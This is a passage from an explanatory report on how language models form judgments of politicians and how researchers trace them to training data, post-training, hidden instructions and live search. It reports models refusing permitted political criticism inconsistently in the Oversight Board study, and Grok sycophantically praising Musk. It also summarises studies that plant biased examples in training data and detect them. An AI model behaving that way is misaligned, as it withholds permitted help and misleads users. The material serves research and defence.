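Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over N documents. If document z gets a little extra weight ε, the new lowest point is where the slopes balance:

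(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list showing how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how sharply the average loss bends in each direction. The last step is to ask how this shift in the parameters changes the judgment. By the chain rule,

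dJ/dε = −∇J(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

In the formula, the gradient of the judgment shows which parameter changes would make the model favor Hale. The gradient of the document's loss shows which changes would make the document harder to predict, and the minus sign reverses their direction because training makes documents easier to predict. The inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients shrinks changes in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the corpus.

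An example with two parameters shows why the curvature matters. Suppose J rises by 1 for each unit increase in either parameter. Document A's gradient is (−2, 0), document B's is (0, −1), and the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. A's influence is 2/10, or 0.2, and B's is 1/1, or 1. Without the curvature, A would score 2 and B would score 1, which reverses the ranking.

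Each document has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/N, and its estimated contribution is its influence divided by N. A document's influence on a log-odds judgment is its influence on the log-probability of "honest" minus its influence on the log-probability of "dishonest". If a document raises both log-probabilities after Hale's name by the same amount, the two influences cancel out.

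### What has to give at scale

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, training of language models stops well before that, and many different parameter settings would work equally well. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian may then have no usable inverse, leaving the formula undefined. Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with a related, better-behaved matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and adding a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal.

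The repair changes what the formula estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the result approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the model would change if a document were given extra weight while penalties kept the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. Retraining from scratch doesn't impose these penalties, so it could produce a quite different model. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

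The curvature matrix is also far too big, with 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They covered only base models and only some of the layers. They could also search just a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential documents.

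The researchers found that larger models drew on text related in meaning, not just in wording. When an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, the passages that most influenced an 810-million-parameter model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little else in common with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A large model's opinion of a senator might likewise depend on stories about other politicians in similar trouble.

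The study also found that influence fell almost to zero when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite order. A sentence that begins with "the most dishonest man in the Senate" and ends with a name may therefore have less effect on how a model continues from that name than a sentence that begins with the name. Counting mentions or averaging their sentiment would treat the two sentences as equal.

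### Similar gradients and shared words

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method efficient enough to run the calculation on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its pretraining corpus. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies a rough curvature correction, and scales every gradient to the same length. It then scores each passage by how closely the direction of its gradient matches that of the gradient for the model's answer. The scaling keeps long passages from scoring high just because their gradients are large. The compressed gradients still take up 87 terabytes.

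The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. They used each method to retrieve the ten best passages for each of 5,415 facts. They then checked whether any of the ten stated the fact, and how much one extra training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer.

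| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average gain from one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 points |
| Gradients without scaling or the full curvature correction | 1.5% | +0.04 points |

BM25 is much better at finding text that states the fact, while TrackStar is better at finding text that influences the model. The test of influence is somewhat biased toward TrackStar, because a training step follows a passage's gradient, and TrackStar uses that gradient to rank passages. This test also measures the effect of showing the model a passage once more at the end of training, when a passage that mattered early on may change it little.

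Many of the passages that influenced the model never stated the fact in question. For the statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a California political scientist whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a person may guess from associations between names and nationalities. A model's judgment of an obscure official could similarly come from passages about people with the same surname. For very common facts, fewer of the top passages were relevant. The model may have learned these facts so early that their gradients had nearly vanished by the end of training, and the same could be true of its opinion of a president.

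*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching text instead of using gradients. It uses the same kind of index that makes it possible to count names in trillions of tokens. It finds every stretch of a model's answer that appears word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes less than five seconds for a typical answer.

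The tool is useful for checking where a quotation or a claim about a senator has appeared before. But Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents it finds as causes of the answer. If a model writes that Hale "has faced criticism for the handling of the budget", the matching pages may be about a mayor and two finance ministers. A document that did shape the model's view of Hale won't appear if the model expresses that view in new words.

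Text matching is also poorly suited to tracing short judgments. A one-word verdict such as "untrustworthy" occurs in a great many documents, so a match does little to identify its source. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The low share for decisions is unsurprising, since a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it.

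### Finding planted examples about Joe Biden

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on an opinion about a real politician. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a clean set of about 1,000 examples for turning a base model into an assistant. The biased examples came from the hostile data that Yan and colleagues had used on Alpaca. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined set and tried to find the planted examples by their influence.

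As intended, the added examples increased negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, although each figure comes from only ten two-choice questions. One question asked how people generally view Biden's approach to economic policy, so it was partly about public opinion, not just the model's own judgment.

Panda and colleagues argue that a single influence score is misleading because training is random. Suppose removing one example always improves a model by 0.1%, while removing another improves it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both removals have the same average effect, but someone who retrains once will probably see only the effect of the first.

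They therefore treat influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine many models trained with an example and many trained without it. If an observer who sees only a model's results can easily tell which kind it is, the example is influential. The observer can make two kinds of error. Let α be the rate of deciding that the example was absent when it was present, and β the rate of deciding that it was present when it was absent. The influence is

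μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. If the observer is only guessing, μ is 0. With α at 5% and β at 20%, it is about 2.5.

Training hundreds of models for every example would take too much compute, so f-INE estimates μ from one run. At 100 points during training, it compares the gradient of a test question with that of a batch that includes the example, and with that of a batch that doesn't. It uses these two sets of comparisons in place of the two groups of models.

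f-INE ranked more than 60% of the hostile Biden examples in its top fifth. LESS, an older method that averages gradient similarity over the training run, ranked 44% there, and a random ranking would put 20% there. The f-INE scores also varied 64% less than the LESS scores across three training runs. The advantage was clearest for subtle examples. f-INE gave a score of 2.64 to a short story about Biden's childhood that hints he has never lived up to his talk of unity, while LESS gave it 0.04.

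The ranking is still rough in absolute terms. The top fifth of about 1,100 examples contains about 220, of which perhaps 30 were hostile examples about Biden. Deleting all 220 would remove much harmless data and leave up to 20 hostile examples behind. Panda and colleagues scored the ranking by how many planted examples it found, not by deleting those examples and measuring Biden's standing again.

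Tracing a judgment back to pretraining documents would be far harder. The planted examples made up nearly 5% of the Biden training set, about a hundred times the smallest share that had made Alpaca more negative about him. They were all slanted the same way, and the researchers knew which ones they were. In a pretraining corpus, only a tiny fraction of the text is about Biden, and most of it mixes praise, blame and plain reporting.

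### Tracing an attitude instead of a sentence

Most attribution methods start from a single output, which can lead them to documents that merely resemble its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) instead starts from a direction inside the model that corresponds to a trait. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the direction for a trait such as malice by comparing the activations when a model behaves maliciously with those when it doesn't. The method keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the output with the gradient of the activation along that direction.

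In one example, a model recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To check their rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned again. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced malicious behavior the most on all four datasets. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly an example activates the direction, was 20 times as fast and often nearly as good. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples, such as mistakes in school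 mathematics, were unlike the test questions.

The traits in these experiments, malice and flattery, describe the model's own behavior. To trace an opinion of Hale, researchers would need to find a direction for disapproval of a person, perhaps by comparing favorable and unfavorable descriptions of many people, and then measure it in prompts about Hale. If the direction also responded to bad news, it would lead them to documents about floods and budget crises instead of criticism of Hale. No one has yet tested whether the method avoids this error.

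### Checking the rankings

A list of influential documents can look convincing and still be wrong. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues reported a stricter test of attribution methods in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without any sentence that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus got a question right, the removed sentences must have made the difference. A good attribution method should rank those sentences among the most influential.

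For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were among those responsible for the result. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", only 30% were. Facts were also hard to trace, with at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Among the top ten Wikipedia sentences for a fact, 66% mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

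Some errors came from the method itself. About 22% of those Wikipedia sentences had no proper verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text, so a photo caption containing little more than a senator's name could outrank a long investigation of the senator's finances.

The choice of curvature approximation also affected the results. K-FAC, a simpler version of the method Grosse and colleagues used, was the most reliable overall, TrackStar was best for facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. For two of the four grammatical constructions, the methods worked well only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. This supports using log-odds for judgments of people. But the models were small, and each was trained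 only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

Another paper from the same month, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), examined whether different methods agree by comparing 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, or shared words. One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. Between methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used text-comparison models and the other used shared words.

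Experts hired by Hale's lawyers and by a newspaper they blame could use different published methods and get different lists of documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Even if the experts' lists agreed, both could be wrong, because two gradient methods can share the same errors.

Removing the top-ranked documents and training again is a better check. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a method that adjusts one copy of a model to make a sentence the model has written more likely, and another copy to make it less likely. The method then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. The researchers trained a small model on literary texts, removed the 20 to 100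 top passages for a sentence, and retrained from scratch. This made the model worse at predicting the sentence than removing the passages chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or a text-comparison model did. The result is encouraging for tracing judgments, because an author's attitude, like literary style, is spread over many passages. But the retraining covered only four sentences and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

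### Why an opinion is harder to trace than a fact

A fact such as a birthplace has one right answer, and relatively few documents state it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%). Answers to mathematical reasoning questions didn't often appear there, and individual documents had much less influence. The models seemed to draw on many examples of how to solve that kind of problem.

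A model's opinion of a senator probably lies between the two. It depends on a few major events, but also on thousands of small descriptions, the model's default view of senators, and what it has learned about which conduct deserves blame. Many of the relevant documents, such as court reports, contain no opinion.

In the toy model, removing one document barely changes the judgment. For the politician with 10,000 mentions averaging −0.4, a default of +0.1 and a weight of 100, removing a single mention with a sentiment of −1 raises the judgment from −0.39505 to −0.39499, a change of 0.00006. If retraining on identical data makes the judgment vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, researchers would need about 1.7 million retrained models with the document and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Removing 1,000 such mentions would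 raise the judgment by 0.066, and a few models of each kind would be enough to detect that change.

Adding up the scores of single documents doesn't give the effect of removing them all together. In the toy model, multiplying the effect of one removal by 1,000 gives 0.060, about 10% below the actual effect of removing 1,000 documents. With real documents the gap could be much wider. If two newspapers report a fraud, removing either report may change nothing, since the model can still learn of the fraud from the other. Each report would then appear to have no effect, although removing both would change the judgment a great deal.

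*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which removing top-ranked documents achieved little. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores did not reliably distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers targeted individual tokens instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

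Matlin and colleagues conclude that attribution is most useful for suggesting which property of the data matters, such as its source or style. Researchers can then test that suggestion by changing the data. In their account, a high attribution score is evidence that a document contributed to a judgment, given the method's assumptions, but it doesn't show which feature of the document was responsible or what would happen if developers removed the document. Even if removing it has the intended effect, that doesn't prove that the reason for removing it was correct.

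### A procedure for one person

For Hale, a defensible investigation would start with a base model whose training corpus and intermediate checkpoints are public, such as one of the Olmo models. Before looking at any documents, the researchers would write the openings and word pairs that define the judgment. They would ask the same questions about 50 comparable senators and report Hale's score relative to theirs. They would also ask separate questions about fame to check whether a later change in the data had altered the model's knowledge of Hale.

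They would then use an index to find every document that names Hale and discard those about other people with the same name. To decide which documents to test, they would rank the rest with at least two methods that use different kinds of information, such as K-FAC and BM25. They would read the top results alongside a random sample of documents about Hale, because a pattern in the top results means little if it is as common in the sample. They would also rank a sample of documents that don't mention Hale, in case much of the judgment comes from documents about a namesake or about politicians in general.

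If many of the top-ranked documents come from one hostile website, the researchers should remove all of that site's pages about Hale, including those with low scores. Removing only the top-ranked pages would leave near-duplicates in place. A group defined by its source also has a meaning outside the experiment, and others can check which pages belong in it.

The group needs a matched comparison. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports one in which removing the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, made models significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered capability by as much but bias by less, so part of the improvement came from losing toxic content and not just from losing text. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences politely had surprisingly little effect on bias, perhaps because the rewriting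 model introduced biases of its own. This is a reason to replace the pages about Hale with unrelated text instead of a neutral rewrite.

For Hale, the comparison group would be pages about the senator from other sites, with similar lengths, dates and numbers of mentions. The researchers would train at least five models on each version of the data. The results might look like this, with invented numbers on the log-odds scale:

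| Training data | Hale's score relative to other senators |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.51 |
| Unrelated pages replaced | −0.51 |
| Other sites' pages about Hale replaced | −0.48 |
| The hostile site's pages about Hale replaced | −0.20 |

The last two versions mention Hale equally often, so exposure doesn't explain the difference between them. Compared with the other sites' pages, the hostile site's pages lowered the score by 0.28, more than half of Hale's original shortfall. The remaining 0.20 must come from other text. If the scores of the 50 other senators had also moved, the change would have affected how the model judges senators in general.

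Repeating only a late stretch of training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with early ones, is practical for a large model. But the model would already have been trained on most of the site's pages before that stretch, so the test would understate their effect. Small models can be trained from scratch without any of the pages, but their judgments may not form in the way a large model's do. Doing both would show whether the effect has the same direction in each case.

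A large effect would show that the site's pages lowered Hale's score, but someone would still have to check whether the pages are accurate. If the site was the only one to investigate a real bribe, removing its pages would raise Hale's score by taking accurate information out of the training data.

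## What later training, instructions and live search add

The investigation of Senator Hale used a base model, but almost everyone who asks a model about a senator uses a finished assistant. The developer has post-trained that assistant, usually given it instructions that users don't see, and often connected it to a search engine. If the assistant describes Hale harshly, the cause could be ten years of hostile coverage in the pretraining corpus or a single article it looked up seconds earlier.

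### Post-training

In January 2025, Rozado, who also measured the slant of Wikipedia, published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. The paper compares how 20 assistants and six base models write about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Each model wrote 15 short texts about each person in response to neutral requests, such as one for the most important facts about the person. GPT-4o mini then labeled each text positive, neutral or negative toward its subject. The assistants tended to write more favorably about people on the left than about people on the right. The base models showed a much milder gap in the same direction.

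Post-training may have widened the gap. Raters judge answers by their own norms, or by what they think their employer wants. The political documents among Olmo 3's example answers lean further left than those in its pretraining text. Post-training can also set the direction of the gap. RightwingGPT, an experimental model fine-tuned on right-leaning text, wrote more favorably about right-leaning public figures than about left-leaning ones.

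But Rozado warns that the difference may come from the measurement, because base models often go off topic or write nonsense. Suppose a base model and an assistant have the same true gap of 0.30 between left and right. If half of the base model's texts go off topic and get a neutral label, its measured gap will be only 0.15.

People about whom nearly everyone agrees, such as Nelson Mandela and Joseph Goebbels, could serve as a check. If the base model's gap between those two is also half the assistant's, its wandering text explains its milder political gap. If the gap is almost as wide as the assistant's, post-training has probably affected political judgments in particular. Comparing the base model with the assistants also isn't a true before-and-after test, because the 20 assistants include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose base models the public can't use.

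An older study of gender stereotypes, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), followed one model through post-training. It counted how often male and female words occurred near the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, then had three versions of the original Olmo write about people in those occupations: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preference ratings. The table shows how far each source was from an even split between men and women, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means that only one gender appears.

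| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After example answers | After preference ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average, all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

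The base model closely followed its corpus, Dolma, and exaggerated the gender imbalance. Post-training largely reversed that bias. Dolma mostly underrepresents women, while the final model overrepresented them in most occupations. The two have the same average score because it measures the size of the skew but not its direction.

Preference training can shift a model in the opposite direction from the lean of its data. In the preference data, raters' accepted answers mentioned men more than women, but the imbalance was smaller than in the rejected answers (12.8% against 20.4%). Because preference training teaches a model the difference between the two, this male-leaning data could push it toward writing more about women. Similarly, if accepted answers about Senator Hale average +0.2 and rejected ones average +0.4, training could make the model less favorable toward Hale even though both sets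 are favorable on average.

Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished sentences and the other two versions questions, so some of the change may come from the prompts. They also discarded outputs that mentioned both genders, which may have made the base model's exaggeration look larger than it was. The model dates from early 2024, and the findings about occupations may not apply to people, because most raters know the stereotype about nurses but few would know which governor gets unfair coverage in the corpus.

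### Refusals

Post-training also teaches models when to decline a request. Refusals make judgments harder to measure because a model can refuse to criticize someone it would rate very poorly. The best data on this comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board sent ten models from six developers the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five, including Chile and the United States, do not.

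Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is uncertain because the sample was only ten places, which the Board picked by hand. The table shows how often three of the models refused to write a flyer against each leader, out of five requests.

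| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
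| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who gets a flyer against Trump and none against Xi may well think that the model is protecting Xi. The models' explanations reinforce that impression. Claude declined to make a flyer about Erdoğan and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it then made all five flyers about Trump.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help criticize Xi, but it expressed almost no approval of China's leadership. The Oversight Board also asked whether each leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The model gave a clear answer to 31 of these questions about China, and only 3% of those answers were favorable.

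Even an apparently favorable answer may not express approval. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the authorities in a restrictive place, but it repeatedly answered that there were no good reasons to protest against them. Across all the models, 57% of answers advising against protest in restrictive places mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive places. Those answers may reflect the danger that the user would be imprisoned for protesting.

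Refusals also leave gaps in the opinion data, since the models declined 41% of these questions for both groups of places. If half of the remaining answers were favorable, the favorable rate for all the questions could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, depending on what the models would have answered. Claude Opus 4.1 declined often, while Grok 4 Fast almost never did. Anthropic states that it trains Claude to be even-handed about politics, and such training can hide a judgment without changing it.

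The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals. It accessed the developers' models through cloud services, turned off the services' content filters, and gave every model the same short instruction to be helpful and do exactly as the user asked, so the instructions in consumer apps can't explain the pattern. Local laws don't fully explain it either. Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. An association between Taiwan and political danger, learned from text, would explain this better than obedience to a law.

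One table in the report contradicts the text about several models. The figures would match the text if some of the table's row labels were in the wrong order, so the error probably doesn't affect the main result.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the requests with invented leaders, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with invented politicians. A model that also refuses to criticize an invented king of Thailand is reacting to the country or the office, while one that refuses only for the real king has learned something about him. The Board asked about both offices and named people, so it could have made a similar comparison, but it did not analyze the two separately.

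### Hidden instructions

Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before the user's message. Changing it can alter an assistant's answers about a person within minutes, without further training. The system prompt was one suspected cause when xAI's Grok began to praise Elon Musk extravagantly on X in November 2025.

Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes a user asking Grok whether Musk or LeBron James was fitter. Grok chose Musk, and also called him a better fighter than Mike Tyson and a better movie star than Tom Cruise. Moore reported for the British radio station LBC that users had noticed the pattern over the previous week, that the praise continued for much of Thursday, November 20, and that Grok stopped answering such comparisons on Friday. Many of the posts disappeared from X.

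Musk wrote on Thursday that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", according to Newswav's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*. xAI replied to the press with "Legacy Media Lies". AllMind's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that the company did not explain the deletions or say whether the praise was related to its recent update to Grok 4.1.

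Musk's explanation is partly right. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reports that users did bait the chatbot with increasingly absurd comparisons. But baiting can't explain its answers to neutral questions. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok to name "the single greatest person in history", it named Musk (MobileSyrup, 2025).

Pretraining explains the full pattern even less well. Admiring coverage might lead a model to rank Musk first among people who build rockets, but it's hard to imagine a corpus in which enough writers call him fitter than a professional basketball player for a model to learn that view. The model's praise extended to boxing and acting, which suggests a general push in his favor. Pretraining also can't explain why the comparisons stopped overnight, since a model's corpus doesn't change that quickly.

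A system prompt or the new version's post-training could produce such a push. Live search may have added to it. Grok can read posts on X, so once its praise of Musk had spread across the site, it may have been finding its own answers. The sudden stop doesn't show which of these was the cause, because xAI could have suppressed the comparisons with a new instruction or a filter in any of these cases. Gizmodo points out that Musk openly works to "fix" Grok when he dislikes an answer. That makes a deliberate change more believable, but it isn't evidence of one in this case.

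After Musk's statement, Grok gave another user a more muted answer, placing Musk's intelligence among the top ten in history. Some of the favorable judgment evidently remained after the worst of the episode, though this is only one answer. xAI could settle most of the question by turning search off, running that week's model with and without that week's instructions, and asking the same questions about other executives. Nobody outside the company can run this test without knowing exactly which instructions were in use.

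### Live search

When an assistant searches the web, software finds pages related to the question and adds text from them to the prompt. The assistant can then draw on that text in its answer, so a favorable page about a person can affect answers on the day it appears.

In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots answered questions about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need labels for their sources. Its figure is easy to interpret because it only counts whether an answer cited such a site. But it doesn't show how often a partisan site changed an answer, since a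 chatbot could cite one just for a candidate's date of birth.

NPR's tests a month later show the effect on one candidate more directly. Huo (2026) investigated a network of sites of unknown origin in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites' articles in 19 responses, about half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan. It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann.

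Sixteen stories would be a trivial addition to a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. In a search about a little-known state legislator, they may be a large share of what there is to find. The toy model can include this effect if the retrieved pages count as k extra mentions with an average sentiment of s:

judgment = (n·v + a·v₀ + k·s) / (n + a + k)

Suppose the retrieved pages are very favorable (s = +0.8) and count for as much as 200 ordinary mentions, which is a guess. With the same default and weight as before, a legislator with 100 neutral mentions goes from +0.05 to about +0.43, while the famous politician with 10,000 hostile mentions goes only from −0.40 to −0.37. Search should therefore matter most for the people the model learned least about in pretraining.

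The search software's choice of pages also matters. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots' use of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide controlled by one man. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes its finding that ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. A change in the search results is a simpler explanation for that shift than an update to the model, though an update could also have caused it.

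Sometimes the date alone rules out pretraining as the source of a chatbot's claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that accused the Texas Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, and by November 2, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its false claims. Developers take far longer than 13 days to pretrain and release a model, so the claims must have come from live sources.

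Older information is harder to trace, because the same source can reach an assistant through both training and search. Wikipedia is only a tiny part of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, but it features heavily in search results. States United studied nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six American states and found that Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of all cited links in 2026 and was the dominant source for questions about candidates. If Wikipedia does describe some politicians more harshly than others, search may now pass that slant on to users more strongly than pretraining does.

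A citation doesn't prove that an assistant's judgment came from the cited page. Training may already have made the assistant likely to judge a governor unfavorably, and it may then pick a search result that agrees. To separate the effects of training and search, researchers could ask the same question with search off, with search on, and with search on but the suspected site blocked.

### Isolating the share from pretraining

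These causes can be separated by adding them one at a time. Researchers would ask the base model about Hale and 50 comparable senators, then repeat the questions after each stage of post-training with search off and no system prompt. They would add the app's instructions next, and finally search. On the log-odds scale used for Hale earlier, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

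| Version | Hale's score relative to other senators | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.51 | |
| After example answers | −0.40 | +0.11 |
| After preference ratings | −0.62 | −0.22 |
| With the app's instructions | −0.60 | +0.02 |
| With search | −0.95 | −0.35 |

Users of the app would see a score of −0.95, but the base model accounts for only a little more than half of it. Someone who tested only the app and attributed the whole score to the corpus would estimate the corpus's effect at nearly twice its real size.

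The comparison is fair only if every version gets the same task. Researchers could give the assistants the same unfinished sentences as the base model. They could also show the base model a few neutral questions and answers first so that it replies instead of rambling, as Rozado did when giving base models political tests. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities more extreme, which would spread out the scores of all the senators. Comparing Hale's rank among them would show whether that had happened. An instruction to avoid opinions might weaken the effect of search, so the last two steps need testing in both orders.

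A base model's corpus also includes text that other models wrote. If post-training led earlier assistants to describe Hale unfavorably, a new base model could learn that opinion from their output.

Subtraction can also credit post-training with views the model learned in pretraining. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training mostly selects a character the base model can already play, a harsher assistant may simply be the character that writes like Hale's critics. The table would list that change under post-training.

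Researchers could avoid this problem by pretraining two small models on corpora that differ only in their coverage of Hale, then giving both the same post-training. Suppose the models score −0.51 and −0.11 before post-training, and −0.62 and −0.46 after it. The difference has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.16, so 40% of the coverage's effect remains, about the same share as Graf and colleagues found for companies in their smallest model.

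Anyone with enough computing power can compare Olmo 3 at different stages of training, because its base model and post-training data are public. With ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, outsiders can usually turn off search and leave out the app's instructions by using the developer's API, but they can't question the base model. The judgments they measure therefore combine the effects of pretraining and post-training, and asking the assistant more questions won't separate the two.

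## Ways to reduce the skew, and what to measure it against

Before developers can correct a model's judgment of Senator Hale, they have to decide what an unskewed judgment would be, because knowing which stage of training lowered the senator's score doesn't show that the score is too low. Four standards are plausible: equal treatment of comparable people, agreement with public opinion, agreement with experts, and fit with the documented record. Three invented people show where these standards fail: a dictator who had thousands of opponents killed; Hale, whom we now suppose half the country adores and the other half detests; and a soil chemist whose work only a few dozen colleagues know.

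### Four standards and three people

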